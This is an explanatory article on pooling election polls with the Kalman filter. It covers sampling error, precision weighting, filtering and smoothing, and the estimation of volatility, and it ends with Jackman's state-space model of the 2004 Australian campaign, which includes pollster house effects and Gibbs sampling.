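# Pooling election polls with the Kalman filter: Jackman's model and its extension to races with several candidates

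## Why polls are pooled

Pollsters ask a sample of voters which party or candidate they would vote for, and use the answers to estimate support in the whole electorate. Poll pooling combines polls from several pollsters into one estimate of current support. Many news sites do this with a simple average. Political scientists also use statistical models in which true support is a hidden quantity that changes from day to day, and each poll measures it with some error. The usual reference for a contest between two sides is Simon Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), a study of the 2004 Australian federal election. Later work extends the approach to races with many parties or candidates.

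Australian polls from late 2026 show why pooling is useful. Roy Morgan's *Federal Vote* (2026), a poll of 2,636 electors between 16 and 29 November, had the right-wing populist party One Nation on 21.5%, the governing Labor Party on 23.5%, and the Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, on 26.5%. A week later, The Queenslander's *Labor primary vote crashes as coalition rises in polls* (2026) reported two more polls. Resolve had One Nation and the Coalition on 26% each and Labor on 25%, while Redbridge had One Nation on 28% and the other two on 25% each. The three figures for One Nation span 6.5 points. Some of that spread is chance, some may be real movement, and some probably comes from differences in how the firms conduct their polls.

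### What a poll estimates

A poll estimates how people would vote if the election took place on the day of the interview. In Australia, it can estimate either of two vote shares, because voters rank the candidates. The first-preference share (or primary vote) is a party's share of first choices. The two-party-preferred share is a major party's share after each vote for any other party has gone to Labor or the Coalition, whichever the voter ranked higher.

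The Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined* explains that if no candidate in a seat has more than half of the first preferences, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority. In the Tasmanian seat of Denison in 2010, the independent Andrew Wilkie came third on first preferences with 21.26%, behind Labor on 35.79% and the Liberals on 22.65%. He still won with 51.21% after officials excluded the Socialist Alliance, Green and Liberal candidates in turn and transferred their ballots.

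The final count in Denison was between an independent and a Labor candidate, so it gave what the AEC's *Glossary* calls a two-candidate-preferred result. The two-party-preferred figure needs a separate, notional count. Virginia Lindenmayer of the Parliamentary Library explains in *2025 Australian Federal Election* that after every election the AEC distributes preferences to Labor and the Coalition, regardless of which candidates finished in the top two. This gives one national figure for the contest between the two blocs.

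A party's share of first preferences can differ widely from its share of the two-party-preferred vote. In 2025 Labor won 34.56% of first preferences and 55.22% of the two-party-preferred vote, according to the AEC's *First preferences by party*. About a third of voters had put neither Labor nor the Coalition first, and roughly three-fifths of their ballots went to Labor through preferences. The gap was smaller in 2004, when the Coalition's figures were 46.7% and 52.74%.

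Pollsters therefore need an extra step to estimate the two-party-preferred share. Respondents give a first choice, and the pollster either asks supporters of minor parties which major party they rank higher or assumes that preferences will flow as they did at the last election. The choice of method matters more now that One Nation rivals the Coalition. In *The Flat Field*, the Tasmanian election analyst Kevin Bonham (2026) counted five pollsters that also publish a "shadow" figure for Labor against One Nation, all by asking respondents. Bonham suspects that this method understates One Nation. Close to half of Coalition voters copy their party's how-to-vote card, so if the card favours One Nation, many who tell a pollster they prefer Labor will rank One Nation higher on the ballot. Who is ahead can also depend on which party Labor faces. In the Redbridge poll, Labor would win only if One Nation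 were its main opponent.

### Sampling error and the margin of error

Suppose that a proportion p of all voters supports a party and that a pollster interviews n of them at random. The share of supporters in the sample will differ from p by luck of the draw. This is sampling error, and its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In large samples the error follows a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Hence the figure that pollsters publish:

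margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so the pollster uses the poll's estimate instead. With 1,067 respondents and a share near 50%, the margin of error is 3 points. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls*, if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value.

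The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many interviews. Going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 reduces it only from 3.1 points to 2.2. Jackman points out that each further interview costs about the same, so extra precision soon becomes too expensive. Most media polls in 2004 had between 1,000 and 1,500 respondents.

The formula also tends to understate the error, because it assumes a simple random sample and few polls have one. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, warns that weighting a sample to match the population can widen the margin substantially. Statisticians express this as a design effect, a factor that multiplies the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, a poll of 1,000 has the precision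 of a simple random sample of 667, and its margin grows from 3.1 to 3.8 points. Strictly, the margin has no meaning for online panels that people join by choice. It also doesn't cover errors from question wording, refusals or wrong guesses about who will turn out. A rule of thumb in AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* is that the real potential for error is about twice the reported margin.

### How many interviews a small shift requires

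News coverage of polls is mostly about change, which is harder to measure than support at a single time. Two separate polls have independent sampling errors, so their variances add, and if the polls are the same size, the margin of error on the difference is √2 times the margin on one poll. For two polls of 1,000 people, it is about 4.4 points (ABC News' *Sampling Error* gives 4.5). If a party goes from 48% to 51% between two such polls, its support may not have changed.

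One can turn the question round and ask how many respondents would be enough. Call the true change d. The standard error of the difference between two polls of n respondents each is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A researcher who works at the 95% confidence level reports a change only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have a 95% chance of clearing that bar, the true change must lie a further 1.645 standard errors above it, so d has to equal about 3.6 standard errors. Solving for n gives

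n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

With p at 50% and d at one percentage point, n is about 65,000 respondents in each poll, which is Jackman's figure. If we accept a 90% confidence level and an even chance of detecting the change, the true change need only equal the detection threshold of 1.645 standard errors, and n falls to about 13,500. Larger changes need far fewer respondents because n is inversely proportional to d².

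| True change | Confidence level | Chance of detecting it | Respondents in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 95% | 95% | about 65,000 |
| 1 point | 90% | 50% | about 13,500 |
| 4 points | 95% | 95% | about 4,000 |
| 4 points | 95% | 50% | about 1,200 |

A one-point swing can decide a close election, but at the sample sizes most commercial pollsters use, the chance of detecting one is below one in ten. For two polls of 1,400 people each, the chance is about 8%, and roughly one in thirteen of those apparent detections would show support moving in the wrong direction.

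Between mid-June 2004 and the election on 9 October, five Australian pollsters published 66 national polls with a little over 72,000 interviews in all. That is barely enough for one of the two samples of 65,000. A method for tracking small movements therefore needs information beyond the number of interviews, and the obvious source is that opinion today is usually close to opinion yesterday.

### Weighting polls by their precision

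Take first the easy case of two unbiased polls in the field at the same time. Poll A gives the estimate y_A with standard error s_A, and poll B gives y_B with standard error s_B. Any weighted average w·y_A + (1 − w)·y_B is a fair estimate of the same share, and its variance is

w²·s_A² + (1 − w)²·s_B²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance, w = s_B²/(s_A² + s_B²). The expression is tidier in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Write P_A = 1/s_A² and P_B = 1/s_B². Then

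pooled estimate = (P_A·y_A + P_B·y_B)/(P_A + P_B)

and the pooled standard error is √(1/(P_A + P_B)). Precisions simply add up, so every further poll narrows the estimate.

In Jackman's example, poll A puts the Coalition at 53% of the two-party-preferred vote with 1,400 respondents, and poll B puts it at 50% with 2,500. The standard errors are 1.33 and 1.00 points, and the margins of error are 2.6 and 2.0. With shares written as proportions, the precisions are about 5,620 and 10,000, so poll A gets 36% of the weight and poll B gets 64%. The pooled estimate is 0.36 × 53 + 0.64 × 50 = 51.1%, with a standard error of 0.80 points and a margin of error of 1.57. Jackman gives the margin of error as 1.5, but the accompanying interval, 49.5% to 52.6%, matches 1.57.

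Almost all of the gain comes from having two polls rather than from how they are weighted. A plain average of the two would be 51.5%, with a margin of 1.63 points, which is hardly worse than the pooled result. Precision is nearly proportional to sample size when the shares are similar, so the pooled figure is about what a single poll of 3,900 people would have given.

### What averaging leaves out

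The calculation assumes that both polls measure the same number. This is plausible in the example, where the polls are 3 points apart and the margin of error on a difference between samples of these sizes is 3.3 points. It is much less plausible for Roy Morgan's 21.5% for One Nation and Redbridge's 28%. Even if Redbridge had interviewed only 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3.2 points, half the actual gap. Averaging real polls can go wrong for three reasons: support moves, pollsters have biases, and the shares of several parties depend on one another.

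When opinion is moving, an average of recent polls lags behind it. If a party gains a tenth of a point every day, the average of the last 20 days of polls reflects opinion about ten days ago and is a point too low. A shorter window reduces the lag, but it includes fewer interviews, so the average is noisier.

Each pollster also has a persistent bias, or house effect, which comes from choices such as whether to interview by telephone or online, how to weight the sample and how to treat preferences. The average includes these biases in proportion to each poll's weight. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel, but if they run in the same direction, pooling makes matters worse in one respect, because it shrinks the margin of error around a wrong figure. The economists Leigh and Wolfers reviewed the 2004 election and judged that poll-based predictions varied too much between pollsters and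 over time to be particularly useful. They found betting markets steadier.

In a race with several parties, every extra point for one party has to come from the others. A sample with too many One Nation voters has too few of everyone else, so the errors in the shares are linked. This widens the margin of error on one party's lead over another. With two candidates, the margin on the lead is double the margin on either share. In a poll of 1,000 with One Nation at 28% and Labor at 25%, the margin on the lead is about 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 and 2.7 on the separate shares. A poll's precision also depends on the share being estimated, so the weights differ from party to party, and shares pooled one party at a time may not add up to 100%.

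### Latent support and the state-space model

Models like Jackman's start from latent support, written α_t, which is the true share of voters who would vote for a party on day t. Jackman and Luke Mansillo write in *The Campaign that Wasn't*, a study of the 2016 Australian election, that researchers know voting intentions only through imperfect polls except on election day, one day every three years.

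A state-space model describes such a hidden quantity in two parts. One part is about measurement. The result y_i of a poll by pollster j on day t is latent support plus that pollster's house effect δ_j plus sampling error:

y_i = α_t + δ_j + sampling error

The other part is about movement. In the simplest version, a random walk, support today equals support yesterday plus a random shock with mean zero:

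α_t = α_(t−1) + shock

The standard deviation of the shock is the daily volatility, ω, which determines how much weight an old poll gets. If ω were zero, support would never move, and a poll from June would count as much as an equally large one from October. The model would then give one precision-weighted average for the whole campaign. If ω were very large, yesterday's polls would carry almost no information about today. Real campaigns lie in between, and the model estimates ω from the polls along with the other unknowns. This in effect sets the length of the averaging window, which a person would otherwise have to guess. For days without a poll, the model estimates support from the surrounding days. The Kalman filter updates the estimates as each poll comes in.

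The two equations model a single vote share, which is enough for a two-party-preferred contest. With three or more parties, α_t becomes a list of shares that must sum to 100%, and the model has to be extended.

The pooled estimate describes opinion on a given day. AAPOR likewise calls polls "estimates, not forecasts". A forecast must also allow for what may happen between now and the vote. A random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, so its central forecast for election day is today's estimate, with more uncertainty around it. At a daily volatility of 0.2 points, the change over 25 days has a standard deviation of one point (0.2 × √25).

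Forecasters usually combine polls with other evidence. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes forecasts of US presidential elections that use polls, political and economic conditions, and a model of how opinion changes. The US model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) has the same parts as a pooling model: latent opinion for each state and day, a random walk and house effects. But its random walk runs backward from election day, starting from a forecast based on economic and political indicators. A poll from the last week can shift the forecast a good deal, but one from early in the year can shift it only a little because many random steps separate it from election day.

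## How the Kalman filter updates an estimate poll by poll

The Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements that arrive one after another. For polls, it keeps an estimate of latent support, m, and the variance of that estimate, V, for each day. Each new poll updates both. The filter doesn't need to revisit older polls because, if the model is right, m and V already contain all the information those polls provide about current support.

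The model here is the random walk from the previous section, measured by polls that have sampling error but no house effects. Statisticians call this the local level model, or random walk plus noise. (If a house effect is known, one can subtract it from the poll first.) *Local Level Model* (Koopman, 2016) derives the whole filter from one fact about normal distributions, which is how the expected value of one variable changes once a related variable is observed.

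### Predict, then update

Each day begins with a prediction. The daily shock has mean zero, so the best guess for today's support is yesterday's estimate, and m stays where it is. The shock still adds its own variance, ω², so before any new poll the variance is

V_prior = V + ω²

Suppose that a poll then reports a share y with sampling variance s². There are now two independent estimates of the same number, the prediction and the poll. This is the problem of pooling two simultaneous polls again, and it has the same solution: weight each by its precision. The weight on the poll is the Kalman gain:

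K = V_prior/(V_prior + s²)

new estimate = m + K × (y − m)

new variance = (1 − K) × V_prior

The difference y − m is the prediction error, and the estimate moves by a fraction K of it, called the gain. If the prediction is very uncertain compared with the poll, K is close to 1 and the new estimate is close to the poll result. If the poll is small and the prediction precise, K is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves. The new variance is always smaller than V_prior, so each poll makes the estimate more certain.

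Meinhold and Singpurwalla, in *Understanding the Kalman Filter* (1983), describe the same steps as repeated applications of Bayes's theorem. The prediction gives a prior distribution for today's support, and the poll gives a likelihood. Together they produce a posterior distribution, which is used to derive tomorrow's prior. To start the recursion, Koopman sets the first variance at ten million times the sampling variance, which amounts to knowing nothing, so the first observation gets a gain of almost exactly 1. Jackman's model of the 2004 campaign starts by assuming that Coalition support lies anywhere between 40% and 60%.

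### A worked example

Suppose a party's estimated support is 50% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, daily volatility is 0.3 points, and the next poll comes five days later. By then the estimate is still 50%, but its variance has grown by 0.09 a day, from 1.00 to 1.45.

The poll has the party on 53% with 1,400 respondents. In squared percentage points, its sampling variance is 53 × 47/1,400 = 1.78. Then

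K = 1.45/(1.45 + 1.78) = 0.45

new estimate = 50 + 0.45 × 3 = 51.3

new variance = 0.55 × 1.45 = 0.80

The standard deviation is now 0.89 points. The poll alone has a standard error of 1.33 points, so the older polls still improve the estimate a good deal, even though they are at least five days out of date.

These figures assume a simple random sample. If the pollster's weighting produces a design effect of 1.5, the poll's variance is 2.67 instead of 1.78, the gain falls to 0.35 and the new estimate is 51.1. An analyst who uses the published sample size without this adjustment will move the estimate too far.

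The new variance depends on the size and date of the poll and hardly at all on its result. If the same poll had put the party on 60%, the estimate would have jumped to 54.6, but the standard deviation would still have been 0.89. The prediction error would have been more than five times its standard deviation, so a person would probably suspect a faulty poll, but the basic filter has no protection against such outliers.

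### Gaps, busy days and polls that take two weeks

On a day without a poll, the filter makes the prediction and skips the update. The estimate stays the same while its variance rises by a fixed amount each day, so the next poll gets more weight after a longer gap. In the example, waiting ten days instead of five would have raised the gain from 0.45 to 0.52.

When several polls share a date, the filter can process them one at a time, without a prediction step between them because no time has passed. Suppose a second poll, of 2,500 people, appears on the same day as the first and puts the party on 50%. Its variance is 1.00, so its gain is 0.80/(0.80 + 1.00) = 0.44, and the estimate falls from 51.3 to 50.7, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Alternatively, one can first average the polls, weighting each by its precision, and treat the result as one large poll, as Political Arithmetic's *Kalman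 Filtering Polls* (2020) does for US presidential polls. Both methods give the same result, whatever the order of the polls.

Most polls are in the field for several days, but the filter treats each as a snapshot of one day, so each poll has to be assigned a date. Jackman uses the midpoint of the fieldwork. Political Arithmetic calls this the standard choice but uses the last day because it is simpler. The difference is trivial for a three-day poll but matters more for a long one. Roy Morgan's poll of 16 to 29 November 2026, for example, ended six and a half days after its midpoint. With a daily volatility of 0.3 points, the change in support over that time has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

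Irregular polling dates can still discourage people from using the filter. Mark the Ballot's *Data Fusion and House Effects* (2018), a post on a blog that pools Australian polls, considered the filter as a quick check on a slower method. The simplest textbook versions assume measurements at regular intervals, but the data were about 100 polls from six firms over almost 700 days, with long breaks at Christmas. The author decided that an adequate version would take too long to write. For a single share, though, it is enough to repeat the prediction step for each empty day. The post also mentions that filters other people had built, which counted only polling days as time steps, gave noisy results. This is probably because such a filter adds the same variance after one day as after a month. The volatility has to be high enough to cover the long gaps, which makes the gain too high when polls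 are frequent.

### Why the gain settles down

Suppose a poll of 1,400 people comes out every day after the first, with a share near 50% each time. The gain falls quickly and then levels off.

| Poll | Gain | Standard deviation after the poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2nd | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 3rd | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 5th | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 10th | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Each day the shock adds ω² to the variance, and each poll removes K × V_prior. When the variance is large, a poll removes more than the shock added, so the variance falls. As it falls, the gain falls too, and each poll removes less. The process stops when the two amounts are equal:

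K × V_prior = ω²

Substituting K = V_prior/(V_prior + s²) turns this into V_prior² − ω² × V_prior − ω² × s² = 0. For ω² = 0.09 and s² = 1.78, the positive solution is V_prior = 0.448, and the gain K is 0.448/(0.448 + 1.78) = 0.20.

If support never moved, nothing would add to the variance between polls, and the gain would shrink towards zero as polls accumulated. Because support does move, old polls lose value as fast as new ones arrive, which limits how precise the estimate can get.

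The limit depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio q = ω²/s², the variance of one day's movement divided by the variance of one poll. In Koopman's notation, the steady gain is 1 + θ, where θ = ½(√(q² + 4q) − 2 − q). Here q is about 0.05. In Meinhold and Singpurwalla's example, the shock variance is 1 and the measurement variance is 2, so the ratio is ten times as high and the steady gain is exactly one half.

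With a constant gain, the filter is the same as exponential smoothing, a much simpler method in which each new estimate is a fixed mixture of the latest observation and the previous estimate. If the gain is 0.20, today's poll has a weight of 0.20, yesterday's 0.16 and the one before that 0.13, with each weight 80% of the next day's. The weighted average age of the polls is four days, so if a party gains a tenth of a point every day, the estimate is about 0.4 points too low. A plain average of the last 20 days would be about a full point too low.

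A plain average can do nearly as well if its window is the right length. For these values of ω and s², the best window is eight days, which gives the average a standard deviation of 0.65 points, against 0.60 for the filter. So when polls of equal size come out every day, the choice of weights matters less than the length of the window. The filter has a larger advantage when polls differ in size and come at irregular intervals, because no fixed window suits the whole campaign.

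### Revising earlier days

A filtered estimate for a given day uses only the polls up to that day. Later polls also help to estimate support on that day, because support can't have moved far in between. A smoothed estimate uses both the earlier and the later polls. Computing it takes a second pass through the data, from the last day back to the first.

On the last day, the smoothed estimate equals the filtered one, since there are no later polls. For every earlier day t, with filtered estimate m_t and filtered variance V_t, the recursion is

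J = V_t/(V_t + ω²)

smoothed estimate for t = m_t + J × (smoothed estimate for t + 1 − m_t)

smoothed variance for t = V_t + J² × (smoothed variance for t + 1 − V_t − ω²)

The factor J is a weight, like the gain. It is close to 1 when the filtered estimate is uncertain compared with one day's movement, and most of the correction that later polls make to the estimate for day t + 1 then carries over to day t. Merkus, Pollock and de Vos (1991), in *A Synopsis of the Smoothing Formulae Associated with the Kalman Filter*, derive many other versions of the calculation.

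In the worked example, the filtered estimate was 50 on the first day and 51.3 after the poll five days later. A single backward step can cover the five-day gap if 5ω² replaces ω², which gives J = 1.00/1.45 = 0.69. The smoothed estimate for the first day is 50 + 0.69 × 1.35 = 50.9, and its standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.83. On the days between, the smoothed estimates lie on a straight line from 50.9 to 51.3, while the filtered estimates stay at 50 until the second poll. Jackman's model likewise uses the polls before and after a day without polls to estimate that day, which is how 66 polls can yield an estimate for each of 114 days.

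When polls are frequent, later polls are as useful as earlier ones, so smoothing improves the estimates considerably. The next table gives the long-run results for one daily poll of 1,400 people. Each poll alone has a standard error of 1.33 points.

| Daily volatility (points) | Steady gain | Standard deviation, filtered | Standard deviation, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
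| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Smoothed estimates suit a historian who wants to know when opinion shifted. During a campaign, there are no later polls to refine the most recent estimate, so its precision is always that of the filtered estimate. Each new poll can also change the line on a smoothed chart for dates weeks in the past. The chart is therefore a poor guide to what the polls showed at the time, and a fair test of a method's real-time accuracy has to use its filtered estimates.

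### Estimating daily volatility from the prediction errors

So far ω has been given, but in practice analysts have to estimate it. To do so, they can use the prediction m that the filter makes before each poll and the variance that the prediction error should have, F = V_prior + s². In the worked example, F is 1.45 + 1.78 = 3.23, so the prediction error should have a standard deviation of 1.80 points. The actual error was 3 points, and an error at least that large would occur about one time in ten.

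If the model is correct, the prediction errors are independent of one another and normally distributed. The probability density of the whole series of polls is then the product of the densities of the separate errors. Write v_i for the prediction error of poll i and F_i for its variance. The log-likelihood is

log L(ω) = −½ × Σ [log(2πF_i) + v_i²/F_i]

Each trial value of ω gives a different set of predictions and variances, so one runs the filter for many values and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. If ω is too low, the F_i are too small for the actual prediction errors, and the terms v_i²/F_i become large. If ω is too high, the F_i are larger than the errors justify, which makes log F_i large. Jackman estimates ω by simulation instead.

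A single poll contains little information about ω. In the example, the likelihood of the 3-point error is highest at a daily volatility of about 1.1 points, but that is only 1.5 times the likelihood at 0.3. If the poll had shown 50.5, the likelihood would have been highest at zero volatility.

A long series contains more information, because sampling error and real shifts affect it differently. If one poll is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, so changes caused by sampling error tend to reverse, while real shifts last. Koopman shows that for equally spaced observations the correlation between one change and the next is −1/(q + 2), where q is the variance of the real shifts divided by the variance of the sampling error. The correlation is −0.5 if there are no real shifts and 0 if there is no sampling error. For a daily poll of 1,400 people and a volatility of 0.3, it is −0.49,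 which is very hard to tell from −0.5 over one campaign. Changes over several weeks are more informative, because real shifts accumulate and sampling error does not.

With 66 daily polls of 1,400 people and a true ω of 0.3, standard large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the estimate of ω. An estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 would therefore be unsurprising.

Using the wrong value of ω has little effect on the accuracy of the estimate of support. With ω at 0.2, the filter's steady gain is 0.14 and the true standard deviation of its errors is 0.63 points. With ω at 0.4, the gain is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.61, and both standard deviations are close to the 0.60 that the correct value would give. The reported uncertainty is affected more. With ω at 0.2, the filter would report a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.63, so its intervals would be about a fifth too narrow.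 An analyst who uses only the single best value of ω also leaves out the uncertainty about ω itself.

### When the filter is optimal

Political Arithmetic calls Kalman filters "the optimal way to combine polls". This is true under certain conditions, some of which the post mentions. Support must move as the model specifies, and each poll must equal true support plus an error with mean zero. The shocks to support and the sampling errors must be independent of one another and from one time to the next. The analyst must know their variances and start from a correct estimate and variance. The filter then has the smallest mean squared error of any method that takes a weighted sum of the polls. If the shocks and errors are also normally distributed, no method has a smaller mean squared error.

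For a large party, assuming a normal distribution is the smallest problem, because sampling error is very nearly normal with a thousand or more respondents and a share near 50%. The starting values also have little effect fairly soon. In the example with daily polls, the starting value of 50% has a weight of only 5% in the estimate after ten polls.

The conditions on the errors are harder to meet. House effects violate the assumptions that the errors have zero mean and are independent. Nobody knows the true variance of a weighted online poll, so Political Arithmetic adds an extra amount to each poll's sampling variance. This lowers the gain, but the size of the extra amount is a matter of judgement. Whether opinion follows a random walk is an empirical question.

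The filter also has less information for predicting the next value in polling than in its original uses. An engineer tracking a satellite, an example in Meinhold and Singpurwalla, can predict its next position from its speed and the laws of physics, and the measurements only correct that prediction. Mark the Ballot points out that a random walk has no comparable basis for prediction, so all the improvement has to come from averaging.

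### From engineering to opinion research

Rudolf Kalman published the filter in a 1960 engineering paper, *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. NASA's use of it in the Apollo programme made it widely known among engineers. Also in 1960, the economist John Muth looked for a process for which Milton Friedman's "adaptive expectations" would be the best possible forecasts. People with such expectations correct their last forecast by a fixed fraction of its error, a method called exponential smoothing. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* restates Muth's result with the Kalman filter.

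Statisticians took longer than engineers to adopt the Kalman filter. Meinhold and Singpurwalla wrote in 1983 that much of the literature was still in engineering journals, in a language and notation alien to statisticians. They credit Harrison and Stevens, who worked on forecasting in the 1970s, with the first Bayesian version. Andrew Harvey was the main influence in econometrics. His work in the 1980s covered how to calculate the likelihood from prediction errors and how to treat missing observations. Jackman cites Harvey's 1989 book *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter* for the filter's use in econometrics.

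Beck (1990), in *Estimating Dynamic Models Using Kalman Filtering*, showed political scientists how to use the filter for maximum likelihood estimation. The article puts several kinds of model into state-space form, including time-series models with measurement error, and gives computer code in an appendix. Its main application is the approval rating of US presidents. Beck rejected the hypothesis that approval follows rational expectations, and also used the filter to handle gaps in the approval series and check whether simple interpolation across them was good enough. Beck's aim was to explain approval, so measurement error was mostly an obstacle to estimating other things. *Measurement Models for Time Series Analysis* also used the filter to correct for random error, in both the explanatory and dependent variables. Its example is the effect of public opinion about nuclear power on the US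 regulator's enforcement decisions.

In *Tracking opinion over time*, Green, Gerber and De Boef (1999) aimed to measure opinion itself. They claimed that the filter and smoother can help survey researchers tell true changes in opinion from sampling error, measure opinion at a given time more precisely by accumulating information across surveys, fill in missing observations with a proper measure of uncertainty, and improve forecasts. Their examples use party identification, the party that respondents say they belong to or feel close to, and they describe the reduction in sampling error as dramatic.

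Party identification is a favourable case for the filter because it usually changes slowly. As the table of daily volatilities shows, the slower opinion moves, the more neighbouring surveys can improve an estimate. Vote intentions may move faster during a campaign, which would make the gain in precision smaller. The claim about forecasts also requires more of the model than the other three claims do. With a random walk, the filter makes the starting point of a forecast more accurate but can't predict which way opinion will move.

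In *Small continuous surveys and the Kalman filter*, a Statistics Norway paper, Lind (2002) writes that analysts seldom treat repeated surveys as time series, and uses the filter to construct an estimator for such surveys.

Green and Gerber put a program called Samplemiser on a Yale website, where anyone could enter a series of polls and get filtered and smoothed estimates. Gallup began to report Samplemiser's results in February 2006, as Mystery Pollster's *Gallup & The Samplemiser* describes. President Bush's approval had gone from 42% to 39% in two Gallup polls a few days apart, and the smoothed estimate was 41%. An average of the last three polls was also 41%, so the example provides little evidence about which method is better. By that October, Jacob Eisenstein of MIT had a Kalman filter online for the US Senate elections. Bauhoff (2006), in *Predicting Elections*, recommended the filter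 as a way to decide how much extra weight recent polls should get.

Mystery Pollster reports that Samplemiser took account of sample sizes, the time between polls and any long-term trend. It mentions no correction for the pollster's bias. Gallup did not need one for its purpose, because a constant house effect shifts a single firm's whole series up or down without altering the changes between polls. In a series that mixes several firms, a switch from one pollster to another can look like a change in opinion, and the likelihood will then peak at too high a value of ω. Pooling polls from different firms therefore requires an estimate of each firm's house effect.

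## Jackman's model of the 2004 Australian campaign

Jackman's model jointly estimates latent support, daily volatility and each pollster's house effect from the polls of a single campaign. That campaign ended on 9 October 2004, when John Howard's Coalition government won re-election with 52.74% of the two-party-preferred vote.

### The polls

Five organisations produced the 66 polls. ACNielsen, Newspoll and Galaxy interviewed by telephone, and Roy Morgan interviewed face to face except for one final telephone poll. The Australian National University (ANU) ran a daily online poll with the website ninemsn from 12 September until the day before the election. Its respondents chose to take part, and they averaged only 685 a day.

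The poll results varied widely. The Coalition's two-party-preferred share ranged from 42% in an ANU poll to 54% in one Galaxy and two Nielsen polls. This 12-point range within four months was wider than the 10.1-point range of results across all 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Jackman found that differences between pollsters accounted for 41% of the variance in the poll results. A smooth time trend on its own explained 1%.

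The ANU series, which turned out to be the least favourable to the Coalition, began in the middle of the campaign and added a poll every day. A simple average of the polls would have shown Coalition support dropping when the series started, even if no voter had changed their mind.

### The equations and priors

N(a, b) denotes a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. All quantities are in percentage points. Poll i comes from pollster j, and day t is the midpoint of the poll's fieldwork. The days run from 18 June (day 1) to the election (day 114).

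y_i ~ N(α_t + δ_j, σ_i²)

α_t ~ N(α_(t−1), ω²) for t = 2, …, 114

α_1 ~ Uniform(40, 60)

α_114 = 52.74

δ_j ~ N(0, 7.5²)

ω ~ Uniform(0, 1)

The sampling error σ_i is calculated from the poll's result and sample size, using the usual formula for a simple random sample. The model treats it as known and makes no allowance for weighting or for respondents who select themselves. It also assumes that each pollster has one house effect for the whole period. Before relying on this assumption, Jackman asked the five organisations whether they had changed their procedures during the campaign, and they said they had not. Morgan did switch to the telephone for its last poll, but the model ignores this change.

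The model could not separate support from house effects using the polls alone, so it sets α_114 to the election result. It treats the result as exact, which is reasonable because the result is a count of votes. The state totals in the Australian Electoral Commission's *2004 Federal Election House of Representatives Two Party Preferred By State* (2005) add up to 6,179,130 votes for the Coalition out of 11,715,132, or 52.74%.

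The prior distributions express what the analyst believes before seeing the polls, and here they are deliberately loose. The prior on house effects allows a bias of up to about 15 points in either direction. For a pollster with ten polls of 1,400 people each, if support were known, the polls would determine 99.7% of the estimated house effect and the prior only 0.3%. The cap of one point on ω is also loose. A random walk with that volatility would have a standard deviation of 10.6 points over the 113 daily steps, which is more than the range of the 22 earlier election results.

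### From the Kalman filter to Gibbs sampling

Jackman calls the model "essentially a Kalman filter". The description fits its structure, a random walk measured by noisy polls. If ω and the house effects were known, the filter and smoother would give the estimates in a fraction of a second. In *dlm*, the guide to a software package for such models, Petris (2009) notes that filtering and smoothing are enough when all parameters are known, but that this almost never happens in real applications.

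Jackman estimated the unknowns by Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) simulation. A Gibbs sampler starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns and then redraws them in turn, each time treating the others as known. Each round of Jackman's sampler has three steps.

1. Draw a path of daily support, given the current house effects and ω.
2. Draw each house effect, given the path. The differences between a firm's polls and the path are now simple measurements of its bias, so their precision-weighted average gives the centre of the distribution to draw from.
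3. Draw ω, given the path. The 113 daily changes are now visible, and their typical size indicates the volatility.

After many rounds, the sampler draws values about as often as their probability given the polls implies. The estimate of support on a given day is the average of that day's draws, and the middle 95% of those draws form its interval. Jackman ran the sampler for 26 million rounds, discarded the first million because they might still depend on the starting values, and kept every thousandth of the rest, which left 25,000 draws.

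The run has to be this long because each round changes the values only a little. The simplest way to draw the path is one day at a time. Suppose that ω is 0.3 points and that there is a poll of 1,400 people on the day being drawn. The support currently assumed for the days before and after gets 97.5% of the weight in the draw, and the poll gets 2.5%. The new value stays within a few tenths of a point of its neighbours, so the whole path moves very slowly. Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, show in simulations that samplers of this kind become inefficient when successive states depend strongly on each other.

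A faster method for models like Jackman's is to run the Kalman filter forward and then draw the whole path at once, working back from the last day. Petris describes this as "a simulation version of the Kalman smoother". Jackman cites one of the papers that introduced it but doesn't say how his sampler drew the path. Even with this method, the sampler would have been slow to correct the path's overall level, because if the path is too high, the house effects drawn from it will be too low, and these make the next path too high.

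The intervals from this computation include the uncertainty about ω and the house effects. The draws also make it easy to answer questions about several unknowns at once. For example, the Coalition's support on the day the election was called was below its final result in 97.7% of the draws, so this is the estimated probability that it gained support after that day.

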